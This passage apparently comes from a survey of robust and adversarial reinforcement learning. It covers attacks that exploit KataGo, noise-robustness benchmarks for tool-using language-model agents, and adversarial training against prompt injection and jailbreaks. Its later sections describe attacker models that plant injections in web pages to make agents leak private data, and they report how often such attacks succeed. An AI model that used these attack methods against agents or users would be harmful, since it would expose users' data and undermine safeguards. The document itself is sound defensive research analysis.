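| | | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Fresh cyclic | 512 | 81% | just under 5% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% | just under 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

### Training on attack positions

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. According to the project's web page *Adversarial policies in Go*, by May 2023 KataGo won 94 per cent of games against the original adversary even without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the defended program for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which the adversary won 47 per cent of games against it at 4,096 visits.

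Tseng and colleagues beat the December 2023 version of KataGo with another cyclic attack and with a new kind of attack, the gift attack. In the gift attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

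The developers added positions from both attacks to the training games in February 2024. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary's from 91 per cent to zero at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then retrained the 2023 cyclic adversary for 293 GPU-days, about 0.7 per cent of the program's training compute. The retrained adversary won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

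In 2023, retraining the adversary took more compute for each gain in win rate than the original attack had, so Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training might make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of compute. The 2024 attack suggests otherwise, because it achieved a higher win rate with about a quarter of the additional compute, against a program with another year of adversarial training. The comparison is not exact, since the program had a new network design and the attackers had improved their training settings. The attackers also started from an adversary that could already beat a defended KataGo, though attackers can reuse earlier work just as defenders can.

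### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence alternated between training attacker and defender, as ATLA did on the robots. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against a frozen adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate against the adversary stopped improving. The adversary then trained against the new version of KataGo.

KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against each adversary at 256 visits, and it still beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But after the ninth round of defence, the adversary was trained again and won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The original attack and all nine rounds of adversary training took 26 per cent as much compute as KataGo. The last round alone took 1,005 GPU-days, less than 4 per cent of KataGo's compute.

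That adversary had trained against KataGo in every round, which real attackers might not be able to do. Tseng and colleagues therefore also trained a new adversary, starting from a version of the original from before it learned the cyclic attack. The new adversary learned its own form of the attack and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, with just under 5 per cent of the program's compute. At 4,096 visits it won only 4 per cent and had stopped improving. Another new adversary, which started from the finished cyclic attack, won 91 per cent at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096.

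The defence also appears to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 version beat the final defended version in 66 per cent of games. The loss of strength reflects the training method, since a zero-sum game such as Go does not in principle force a choice between strength and robustness.

### A different kind of network

KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. In a 2023 comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online post about these attacks, KataGo's developer suggested that such a network learns a simple local rule for counting the empty points next to a group. The rule would work in more than 99.9 per cent of positions but fail on rings, which appear too rarely in self-play for the network to learn a better rule.

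Tseng and colleagues tested the part of this explanation about the network. They trained a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly, by self-play from scratch. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. The original adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. A retrained version won 78 per cent against it at 65,536 visits. The retrained adversary's total training compute was 467 per cent of the transformer's, mainly because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days. The retraining itself took about 409 GPU-days.

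Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness, though the type of network may still affect how severe it is. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers. They played 30 games against the original adversary from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. A purely convolutional network lost 70 per cent of these games, and the mixed network 24 per cent. Both networks had learned from human games instead of self-play, and Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against either. KataGo's early defences also did well against the original adversary, so this result does not show that the mixed network would resist a new one.

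KataGo's training site lists two new networks from March and April 2026, the second larger than any that Tseng and colleagues attacked. The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not apply to the current program.

### How much does search help?

More search made every attack less successful, but by very different amounts. Eight times as many visits cut the fresh adversary's win rate from 81 to 4 per cent. More than 2,000 times as many visits cut the original adversary's win rate against the undefended 2022 program only from 97 to 72 per cent.

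To judge whether search was an efficient defence, Tseng and colleagues compared these results with games between two copies of the same program, one of which got more search visits. As visits increased, the defended programs' win rates rose more slowly against the strongest adversaries than against copies of themselves. They needed more search to beat these adversaries, which were weak players with one effective trick, than to beat themselves.

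KataGo's developer offers a partial explanation in a comment on the post *Beyond the Board*. The gift attack exploits a blind spot only two or three moves deep, so a modest search can avoid it. KataGo can misjudge cyclic positions for longer, and its search then relies on the same wrong estimates at every step. This does not explain why the two new cyclic adversaries also failed at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against KataGo playing with no more than about 1,000 visits, yet some worked at 65,536 visits and others did not. They suspect that the starting point and chance events in training made the difference.

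Search in Go is similar to reasoning time in a language model, since both add computation to each decision without changing the network. The Go results suggest testing a defence based on extra computation against several adversaries, because a single adversary may be unusually sensitive to it.

### Which small-benchmark findings hold?

Like the robot experiments, the Go experiments show that learned adversaries find failures which other tests miss. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, no one had exploited the cyclic weakness. Protection again depended on the disturbance used in training, and a small change to the attack got past it, even though a human player would defend against all the cyclic attacks in the same way.

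The nine-round defence did worse than ATLA, whose best agents held up fairly well against newly trained adversaries. One likely reason is that the robots' attackers could make only small perturbations, while a Go adversary can steer the game into positions unlike any in training. KataGo's developer points out that cyclic positions differ in many ways, including the size of the ring, the state of the stones inside it and the number of empty points next to each group. An adversary needs only one or two combinations of these features that work, and training on those teaches KataGo little about the others.

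The victims in *Adversarial Policies* were simulated wrestlers and runners that played below human level, so their failures might have come from a lack of skill. KataGo's superhuman skill did not protect it, though it may have made the attack harder. The cyclic adversary needed 10 to 14 per cent of KataGo's compute, while the wrestlers' opponents needed less than 3 per cent as many training steps as their victims. However, compute and training steps are different units, and later attacks on KataGo needed less compute.

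### Did the defences get a fair trial?

Attack positions never made up more than a few tenths of a per cent of KataGo's self-play games. KataGo's training compute grew by about 18,400 GPU-days between December 2022 and May 2024. If half a per cent of that went on attack positions, the defence used about 90 GPU-days, far less than the attackers used. The developers had reason to keep the share low because they also wanted to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games.

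The nine-round defence included many more games against adversaries, but it too was small. Training KataGo took 282 GPU-days, or 1.3 per cent of the compute used for its earlier training. Training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much. The compute needed to find attacks therefore limited the number of rounds, as it does in adversarial training generally. KataGo also learned little from some rounds. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight rarely won once KataGo used 16 or more visits, and KataGo faced the round-eight adversary in its final round of defence.

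More training against the same adversaries would probably not have helped much, because each defence round continued until KataGo's win rate levelled off. Training against a greater variety of attacks might have helped. Tseng and colleagues note that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, so training against a large enough collection might protect the program completely. Building that collection would require a way to find attacks using less compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches for many different situations in which an agent fails, without training an adversary.

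The defences helped at high visit counts. Neither of the two new adversaries could beat the nine-round version at these counts, whereas the original adversary had become effective against the undefended program. The benefit is less clear at lower visit counts. The fresh adversary won over 60 per cent of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended program.

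### Populations and equilibria

Self-play has a known weakness in games with rock-paper-scissors cycles. An agent that plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, and never settles on the safe mixture of all three. Population methods keep a collection of opponents so that the agent cannot forget how to beat earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three of them:

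- Fictitious self-play trains against an even mixture of all earlier versions.
- Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) records how the policies in the collection do against each other, calculates an equilibrium mixture, and trains new policies against it.
- League training includes agents whose only job is to find weaknesses in the main agents.

Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO as a possible defence for Go but did not test it. A league's specialist attackers serve much the same purpose as the cyclic adversary, so they could find the same weakness if they trained for long enough. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that with limited compute, training for each new opponent has to stop early, which fills the population with under-trained policies. This could be a serious problem in Go, because the original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that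 worked against high visit counts. A league with less compute might have stopped training it before then.

The direct evidence on populations comes from much smaller games. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, trained an agent against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights, then trained new adversaries against it. In Laser Tag, where two players on a grid try to hit each other with a beam, adversaries needed on average less than 60 per cent as many training steps to beat ordinary self-play agents as to beat agents trained against populations of 20 to 80. Larger populations generally helped, though the results were noisy. In Simple Push, a game about reaching a hidden target, training against more than two opponents made no significant difference.

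Another approach is to change the learning rule so that the policy moves towards an equilibrium without the need for a population of agents. DeepNash did this in 2022 for the board game Stratego, whose game tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's, so game size alone need not rule it out. Tseng and colleagues list it as a method to try. Strong play against ordinary opponents is poor evidence of low exploitability, as KataGo's record shows, so testing the method would mean training adversaries against the finished program.

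Population training would take a lot of compute at KataGo's scale. Czempin and Gleave train every opponent for as many steps as the main agent, so training with n opponents takes n + 1 times the compute. With 20 opponents, repeating the 2022 program's training would take about 455,000 GPU-days instead of 21,700. Much smaller opponents would reduce the total, and the adversaries that beat KataGo had only about one-fiftieth of its parameters. But KataGo's own network would still have to choose half the moves in every game.

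## Do language-model agents fail under ordinary noise, and does training on noise help?

An agent can fail without an attacker. Users misspell words or change their minds, tools time out, and two tools may have almost the same name. Nobody optimises these disturbances to cause harm. In the robot experiments, random noise did far less damage than an attack of the same size.

Language-model agents handle rewording well and perform slightly worse with typos, but they often fail when a tool returns an error or has misleading metadata. Training on such noise recovers part of the lost performance in models with up to 32 billion parameters. In longer tasks, too much noise during training can stop an agent from learning.

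### AgentRobustBench

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts with 199 short tasks from five existing tests of tool use. In each task, the agent reads a request and a list of tools and must write the correct tool call. The researchers created 3,522 more cases by disturbing these tasks in 22 ways, most of them based on bug reports. In one report, a typo in a request led an agent to call a tool that did not exist. In another, an agent waited forever for a slow tool because the software set no time limit.

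They sorted the disturbances by the part of the decision process each one affects. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, across OpenAI's o4-mini and 20 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

| Group | What changes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typos in the request, or a reworded request, tool description or parameter description | 3 points |
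| Action | The list gains a second tool with the same name, or several similar tools | 15 points |
| "Reward" | The list gains a rival tool, with confusing names or claims about cost and speed | 41 points |
| Transition | The first tool call returns an error, such as a timeout | 29 points |

No model's score fell by as much as 5 points on average across the observation group. Within that group, typos lowered scores by about 8 points and rewording by about 1.

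The label "reward" is misleading because the changes are to the text the agent reads, while the scoring stays accurate. For example, the request gains the phrase "Please use a cost-effective option", and the list gains a tool whose name suggests it is cheap but whose description gives a higher cost. Agents often chose by name and ignored the description.

Robust reinforcement learning would class these cases as disturbed observations. This noise lowers performance by 1 to 41 points, depending on how the changed words affect the choice of tool. Prompt injection also reaches the agent through its observations, but Zhou and colleagues left it for a later version.

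Part of the 41-point average loss also depends on what counts as a correct answer. In two of the six "reward" variants, the researchers added a tool with an abbreviated name and accepted only that tool as correct. An agent asked for the capital of Brazil, for example, had to call cou_info.cap rather than country_info.capital. The original tool was still on the list and nothing in the request ruled it out, so choosing it seems reasonable. No model exceeded 22 per cent on these variants. Without them, the average loss is about 31 points, and o4-mini's loss falls from 33 points to 13.

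The action and "reward" groups also use only four of the five source tests, while the undisturbed score covers all five. Some of the loss may therefore come from differences between the tasks.

### Which runtime errors matter?

After a runtime error, the agent gets one more turn and receives credit if it then makes the correct call. Rejected logins lowered scores by 49 points on average and rate limits by 43, while the other four errors lowered them by an average of 21.

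An immediate retry is most questionable after the two most damaging errors, invalid credentials and rate limits. When credentials are invalid or expired, the agent has good reason to ask the user for new ones, but it gets no credit for doing so. After a rate limit, software should usually wait before trying again. Failures after a timeout are harder to excuse. In one case, the agent already had an account token but asked the user for it again after the timeout instead of repeating the call.

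### Larger models did not reliably lose less

The table compares three families of models. MUA-RL and LoopTool are Qwen3 models trained further with reinforcement learning to use tools. The last column gives the average over all 22 disturbances.

| Model | Accuracy, undisturbed | Loss from misleading metadata | Loss from runtime errors | Accuracy, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 41 points | 29 points | 45% |
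| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 46 | 25 | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 37 | 38 | 52% |
| MUA-RL-8B | 68% | 40 | 23 | 48% |
| MUA-RL-14B | 63% | 33 | 20 | 47% |
| MUA-RL-32B | 68% | 40 | 22 | 53% |
| LoopTool-8B | 71% | 43 | 30 | 48% |
| LoopTool-32B | 78% | 51 | 40 | 51% |

Each loss is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The losses do not shrink steadily as models get larger, but in every family the 32-billion-parameter models got more disturbed tasks right than the 8-billion-parameter ones. In LoopTool, the larger size lost more points because it started from a higher score, but it still finished slightly ahead.

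### Domain randomisation

Robot designers face a related problem, because a policy trained in a simulator may fail on a real robot. Domain randomisation varies the simulator during training, for instance its friction, masses and surface textures, so that the real world is more likely to fall within the range the policy has practised on. The objective is an average over disturbances ξ instead of the worst case:

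max over π of [ average over ξ of the expected return under ξ ]

Training on noise avoids the search for attacks that makes adversarial training computationally intensive. But a rare disturbance has little effect on the average, even when it does a lot of harm.

Zhou and colleagues applied the idea to Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. Their recipe, ToolRL-DR, differs from the existing ToolRL recipe only in its data. Both use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to each prompt (four here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Responses earn points for the right format and the right tool call.

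ToolRL trains on about 4,000 undisturbed examples. The main version of ToolRL-DR replaces all of them with disturbed ones, spread evenly over the 16 disturbances that can be made by editing text alone. This version leaves out runtime errors, which occur only when the agent calls a tool.

| Version of Qwen2.5-3B | Loss from misleading metadata | Loss from runtime errors | Accuracy after runtime errors |
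|---|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 44.6 points | 23.7 points | 37% |
| ToolRL | 45.0 | 31.5 | 32% |
| ToolRL-DR | 33.1 | 23.1 | 41% |
| Supervised counterpart of ToolRL | 44.3 | 57.7 | 2% |

Runtime errors lowered ToolRL's score by 0.315 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered ToolRL-DR's by 0.231, although ToolRL-DR never trained on such errors. Zhou and colleagues describe this as closing 27 per cent of the gap. But the original model lost only 0.237, so most of the apparent gain comes from avoiding a weakness that ToolRL's training without disturbances had introduced. Compared with the original model, ToolRL-DR raised accuracy after an error only from 37 to 41 per cent.

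The gain on misleading metadata is clearer, and a further experiment found that part of it carries over from training on other disturbances. ToolRL scored 18.8 per cent on these cases. Training on only the observation and action disturbances raised this to 23.0 per cent, while a training set of the same size that also included misleading metadata raised it to 30.3 per cent. The loss from duplicate and similar tools barely changed under any version of the training.

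### Did the agent learn to retry?

Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain on runtime errors to more persistent retrying. They counted the failures in which the agent made a wrong call and those in which it made no call. The table adds the successes, which are the remaining cases out of 1,194.

| Response after an error | ToolRL | ToolRL-DR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 386 | 492 |
| Wrong call | 428 | 462 |
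| No call | 380 | 240 |

ToolRL-DR made a second call in 954 cases, against 814 for ToolRL, which fits the explanation. Its calls were also right more often, at 52 per cent against 47. It gained 106 correct answers, whereas making more calls at ToolRL's success rate would have gained it about 66. If the additional retries came on cases of average difficulty, extra retrying accounts for roughly three-fifths of the improvement and better calls for the rest.

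Each case in the experiment contains only one error, so "persistent" is too strong a word for what it measured. In a separate test, the researchers repeated a timeout up to three times, and ToolRL's accuracy fell from 47.7 to 14.6 per cent. They do not report results from this test for ToolRL-DR, which would be the most informative.

More retrying is not always better, either. About 43 per cent of the gain came from rate limits and rejected logins. Even after a timeout, the first call may have gone through, so an agent that repeats a payment could pay twice.

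### Noise in longer tasks

AgentRobustBench mostly tests a single decision. In a longer task, an agent can ask for clarification or work around a faulty tool, but its mistakes can also build up. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on such tasks in *AgentNoiseBench*. They added noise to τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, and to VitaBench, which covers food delivery, shops and travel. They also used search questions that require several facts.

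With user noise, requests are vague, contradictory or full of irrelevant details, or the user drifts off the subject or tests the agent's limits. Tool noise includes errors, missing data, false facts, misleading content and padding. A language model writes the noise and must keep the task solvable.

This noise is only partly random, because the researchers repeatedly revised the noise-writing model's instructions to harm a reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3, as much as possible. They then used the final instructions unchanged for every model. The method resembles an attack built against one policy and reused on others without adapting to each new target.

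The table gives success rates for five of the models. All except GPT-4.1 reason before they answer.

| Model | τ²-Bench, no noise | Tool noise | User noise | VitaBench, no noise | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 30% | 50% | 41% | 31% | 33% |
| o3 | 70% | 57% | 68% | 50% | 46% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73% | 57% | 65% | 51% | 41% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 61% | 72% | 53% | 45% | 45% |
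| Qwen3-Max | 87% | 56% | 78% | 47% | 34% | 40% |

On τ²-Bench, tool noise lowered scores by an average of 22 points across all the models, and user noise lowered them by 7. This matches AgentRobustBench, where unreliable tools also did more harm than badly worded requests. The gap was much smaller on VitaBench, where tool noise lowered scores by 10 points and user noise by 8.

Skill and robustness were not closely related. Qwen3-Max scored highest on τ²-Bench without noise but lost the most to tool noise, 31 points. o3 lost the least, 13 points, even though the researchers give it as an example of the agent they tuned the noise against. The strongest models tested date from 2025, so newer ones may lose different amounts.

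### Training in noisy conversations

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), most of whom also worked on AgentNoiseBench, trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on long tasks in simulated environments. Their method, NoisyAgent, adds users who are vague, contradictory or wordy, and tools that fail or return incomplete, misleading or excessive results.

For each task, the agent makes 64 attempts. At first all of them are free of noise. Later, up to half contain it. The method compares each attempt only with others of its own kind:

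advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. If noisy and clean attempts shared one average, a good attempt at a noisy task could look bad just because the clean version was easier. The method raises the amount and difficulty of a type of noise once the gap in success rate between clean and noisy attempts falls below 5 points.

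The table averages results over the six domains of τ²-Bench and VitaBench. NoisyAgent builds on the comparison method, GSPO, which is related to GRPO.

| Model and measure | Before training | GSPO, no noise | NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, success under noise | 14.9% | 22.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, loss from noise | 4.5 points | 6.6 points | 4.1 points |
| Qwen3-32B, success under noise | 21.5% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
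| Qwen3-32B, loss from noise | 7.2 points | 8.5 points | 5.6 points |

Noise training was at least as useful for the larger model. It raised success under noise by 4.7 points at 32 billion parameters and 3.8 at 8 billion, without lowering success on clean tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning also raised success under noise, but it raised success on clean tasks more, so the gap between them widened. ToolRL had also widened the gap between accuracy with and without runtime errors, and it lowered accuracy after an error.

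The effect of training on noise depends heavily on how the noise is added. On VitaBench's delivery tasks under noise, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 21.5 per cent of attempts after training with the full method and in 16.0 per cent after training without noise. When Chen and colleagues added noise to every training attempt, the model succeeded in only 13.25 per cent, barely above the untrained model's 11.75 per cent. Training directly under attack had a similar effect on the walking robots. ToolRL-DR avoided this problem even though every training example contained a disturbance, perhaps because each example involved only a single decision.

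In noisy retail tasks, Qwen3-8B made 11.4 tool calls per episode after NoisyAgent training, compared with 13.7 after ordinary training, and wrote about twice as much text to the user. The improvement therefore did not come simply from retrying more. Making fewer calls may be better when a tool returns misleading or excessive data, but a failed call often needs repeating.

Chen and colleagues' test somewhat favours their method, because the training noise and the test noise fall into nearly the same categories. The environments and the instructions for writing the noise differ between training and testing, so the agents did not just memorise the test. But the results are little evidence of how the agents would handle an unfamiliar type of noise.

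### Noise inside the policy

A disturbance can also alter the policy itself. Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, for example by pruning it (removing parts of the network) or quantising it (storing the weights with fewer bits). Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* that such compression badly degrades the performance of small agents trained by reinforcement learning.

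They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on two tasks. In WebShop, the agent has up to 15 steps to find and buy a product that fits a description. In ALFWorld, it has up to 50 steps to do household chores by typing commands. They then pruned channels, the intermediate values in the feed-forward part of each layer, starting with those that seemed least important. On WebShop, removing 10 per cent of the channels lowered success from 57 to 30 per cent, and removing 20 per cent lowered it to 2 per cent. On ALFWorld, removing 20 per cent lowered success from 88 to 42 per cent.

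Wang and colleagues contrast this with language modelling and question answering, where models often keep much of their performance after pruning. An agent's mistakes can affect everything that follows. One disturbed agent left out the tags that mark a command, so the environment ignored it. Another chose the right size of blouse but kept clicking on it until it ran out of steps. Task length cannot be the whole explanation, because performance fell less on ALFWorld, which allows more steps. The results also don't show that reinforcement learning caused the fragility, since the researchers did not compare these agents with ones trained another way on the same tasks.

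### What counts as a robust policy?

Wang and colleagues give a definition based on probability. Let J(π^ξ) be the return of policy π after disturbance ξ, and let J̄ be the average of these returns over random disturbances of size at most δ. The policy is robust if

probability that J(π^ξ) ≥ J̄ − ε is at least 1 − β

Here ε is the permitted shortfall, not the perturbation budget, and β is the permitted chance of a larger shortfall. Unlike the worst-case objective in the robot experiments, this definition allows a few disturbances to cause large shortfalls.

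It also measures the shortfall from the average return under disturbance instead of the return without disturbance. A policy that fails equally often under every disturbance would meet the definition, so the success rates in the experiments are more informative than the label "robust".

The training method, SPrPO (stable perturbation-robust policy optimisation), adds random noise to the channels while the agent acts and learns. The difficulty is that an update which helps on average may do harm under some of the noise. Wang and colleagues prove that an update improves the policy with probability at least 1 − β if its expected benefit m is positive and

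σ₁²S₁ + σ₂²S₂ + … ≤ (β / (1 − β)) × m²

Here σᵢ is the size of the noise on channel i, and Sᵢ measures how strongly the benefit of the update depends on that noise. The right-hand side acts as a budget, and the same amount of noise uses more of it on a more sensitive channel. SPrPO therefore makes σᵢ proportional to 1/√Sᵢ, so that every channel uses an equal share. A channel whose Sᵢ is 100 times another's gets a tenth as much noise.

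A second theorem guarantees that repeated updates of this kind lead to a robust policy, but its conditions are strict. The initial policy must already have similar returns under most disturbances. If returns range from 0 to 1 and both the permitted shortfall and its permitted probability are 0.1, each update must help under all but about one in 100,000 disturbances. The practical algorithm roughly estimates sensitivity and benefit from a single batch of episodes, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

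### How well SPrPO worked

The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Disturbance | WebShop, ordinary training | WebShop, SPrPO | ALFWorld, ordinary training | ALFWorld, SPrPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on channels, σ = 0.2 | 18.7% | 30.1% | 65.0% | 75.9% |
| 5% of channels removed at random | 12.2% | 20.9% | 54.6% | 64.6% |
| 20% of channels pruned by importance | 2.3% | 12.4% | 41.7% | 47.1% |
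| 6-bit weights | 45.2% | 55.7% | 87.0% | 91.2% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.6% | 8.2% | 47.8% | 48.1% |

SPrPO helped against most disturbances, including pruning and 6-bit weights, neither of which was part of training. It did not help with 4-bit weights. After pruning, success on WebShop was still only 12 per cent, too low for the agent to be of much use. Each SPrPO training step took 67 per cent longer on ALFWorld and 78 per cent longer on WebShop.

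The separate effect of protecting sensitive channels is less clear. When SPrPO was changed only to apply the same noise to every channel, WebShop success after 20 per cent pruning was 11.1 per cent, close to the full method's 12.4 per cent. Protecting sensitive channels mainly preserved the agent's ordinary skill. The method's benefit also depended on the base amount of noise, and halving that amount gave no consistent improvement over ordinary training.

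### Why methods from small control networks need changes

Wang and colleagues argue that robust reinforcement learning methods for control do not transfer directly to language-model agents. Control policies are usually small networks trained from scratch with frequent rewards. They choose a few continuous numbers, such as joint forces, so a little noise typically changes the action only slightly. A language-model agent writes commands in a strict format, so one wrong token can make a command invalid. It may get its main reward only at the end of an episode, and a bad early decision can ruin the whole attempt.

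The experiments support part of this argument. Wang and colleagues tried SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation), which uses gradients to choose the noise that raises the training loss most. Training collapsed at a scale of 0.1. At 0.005 the agent learned, but on WebShop it was less robust than an ordinary agent against every disturbance in the table. Training also collapsed when they added noise to the weights or removed channels at random.

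But they did not adapt a learned adversary or the smoothness regulariser from the robot experiments, so the failures do not rule out those methods. SPrPO itself draws on control research. Its theory extends an older result about safe policy updates, and its training uses PPO's objective. The amount and placement of the noise needed the most change.

Its tests are also easier than the hardest ones on robots. The disturbances were random or came from standard compression methods, not from an adversary trained to find the most harmful change of the same size.

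## Does adversarial reinforcement learning make language-model agents resist prompt injection?

Several groups have adapted the two-player training used in robust reinforcement learning to language models. One model learns to write attacks while another learns to resist them, much like the agent and adversary in ATLA. In the largest of these projects, OpenAI's GPT-Red, attacks from a trained attacker helped make GPT-5.6 much more resistant to prompt injection, even on a type of task left out of that training. But most of the evidence comes from tests against the same attackers that supplied the training data. In the smaller systems, the gains usually shrink when the attacks come from a different source.

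### ARLAS

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced ARLAS, which trains an agent and an attacker that both start from the same open model (Gemma3 12B or Qwen3 14B). The agent does short tasks on simulated web pages, such as booking a flight, and its prompt includes invented private data such as a password. Before each agent step, the attacker reads the page and writes an injection, which the software inserts at a random line. The attacker wins if any of the private data appears in the agent's tool calls.

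| How the episode ends | Attacker's reward | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks private data | +1 | −1 |
| The agent finishes the task without a leak | −1 | +1 |
| The agent fails the task or runs out of steps | −1 | −1 |

The paper calls this a zero-sum game, although both sides lose in the last row. That outcome is useful because the attacker gets no credit for merely confusing the agent, and the agent gets none for staying safe by doing nothing. In the robot experiments, by contrast, the adversary gains from any drop in the robot's return.

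Training started with imitation because the original models rarely succeeded in either role, which left reinforcement learning few successes to learn from. Larger models played 10,000 episodes, and the smaller models learned to copy the successful episodes. Reinforcement learning then ran for 15 rounds. In each episode the agent faced an attacker drawn at random from all earlier versions, while the attacker trained only against the latest agent. Training the agent against past attackers in this way is the fictitious self-play described in the section on Go.

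On web tasks that neither model had seen, agents from later in training leaked less against any given attacker, and later attackers succeeded more often against any given agent. When Wang and colleagues paired an agent and an attacker from the same stage, the attack success rate rose over training because the attacker was improving faster than the agent.

They then tested the agents on AgentDojo without further training. The table gives the results for Gemma3 12B.

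| Further training | Attack success rate | Task success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| Web tasks without an attacker | 8.0% | 21.4% |
| A frozen attacker that revises its injections | 6.5% | 25.7% |
| Only the latest version of a learning attacker | 6.6% | 23.5% |
| ARLAS | 5.4% | 25.8% |
| SPAG, an earlier self-play method adapted to this task | 5.4% | 26.2% |

ARLAS lowered the attack success rate by less than one percentage point, and for Qwen3 14B the rate fell from 1.6 to 1.4 per cent. There was little room to improve, partly because a model that completes only a quarter of its users' tasks may also fail at many of an attacker's. Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that the population of past attackers is critical. But SPAG was just as robust without such a population, so the evidence for using one comes mainly from the web tasks.

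### Four variations

Four other methods differ from ARLAS in who learns, what earns a reward or which opponents each side meets. Two of them deal with jailbreaks. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, presented Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, used separate models because they expected the two roles to cause conflicting updates to a shared model's weights.

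The other two methods deal with indirect injections. In *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), an attacker can inject text several times during one task and adjust each attempt to what the agent has done so far. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the learning attacker with a search program.

| Method | Who learns | What the defender's reward favours | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
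| Self-RedTeam | One model in both roles | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | Its current self |
| MAGIC | Attacker and defender, in turn | The same | The other side's latest version, frozen for that turn |
| CoER | Attacker and defender | Finishing the task safely (1), failing it safely (−0.2), obeying the attacker (−1) | Current and past versions, for both sides |
| CoDeL | Defender only | Separate scores for refusing the attack, making progress and using the right format | A search for attacks that still beat the current defender |

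Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealised version of their game. Suppose a refusal always scores 0 and a harmful answer scores less. At equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its policy alone. Let V be the defender's average score there. The defender could refuse everything, so V is at least 0. The attacker could switch to any other prompt, so no prompt can leave the defender with less than V. Therefore

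score on any prompt ≥ V ≥ 0

The score averages over the defender's possible answers, so a defender with a good score can still occasionally give a harmful one. Wen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the defender to give its best answer to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never uses.

Both proofs assume that training reaches the equilibrium and that the judge model recognises harm. The first assumption is strong. Self-play that reached equilibrium would also make a Go program impossible to exploit, yet the cyclic attack beat KataGo, which was trained by self-play.

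The second assumption also affects the measurements. On one set of adversarial harmful prompts, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 36.5 per cent of the time before training, 25.5 per cent after Self-RedTeam and 2.3 per cent after MAGIC. But Qwen3Guard, which judged this test, had also supplied MAGIC's training reward. In a different test with GPT-4o as the judge, MAGIC lowered the success rate of the TAP attack from 64 to 36 per cent. An attacker allowed several turns of conversation still succeeded on 85 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 95 per cent before training.

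### How much does an adapting attacker add?

CoER gives the most detailed answer. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B in several ways and tested each version on seven groups of tasks from AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn. In the table, "adaptive" attacks come from a trained attacker that responds to the agent's behaviour during the task. The last column gives the share of tasks the agent finished without obeying the attacker.

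| Training | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Safe completion under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Fixed attack templates | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| A learning attacker, current version only | 4.6% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Current and past opponents for both sides | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, followed by imitation of safe examples | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

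Reinforcement learning lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks by 15.5 points. Training against fixed templates accounted for 10.3 of these points, adding a learning attacker for 2.9, and adding past opponents for 2.4. After this training, one in four adaptive attacks still worked.
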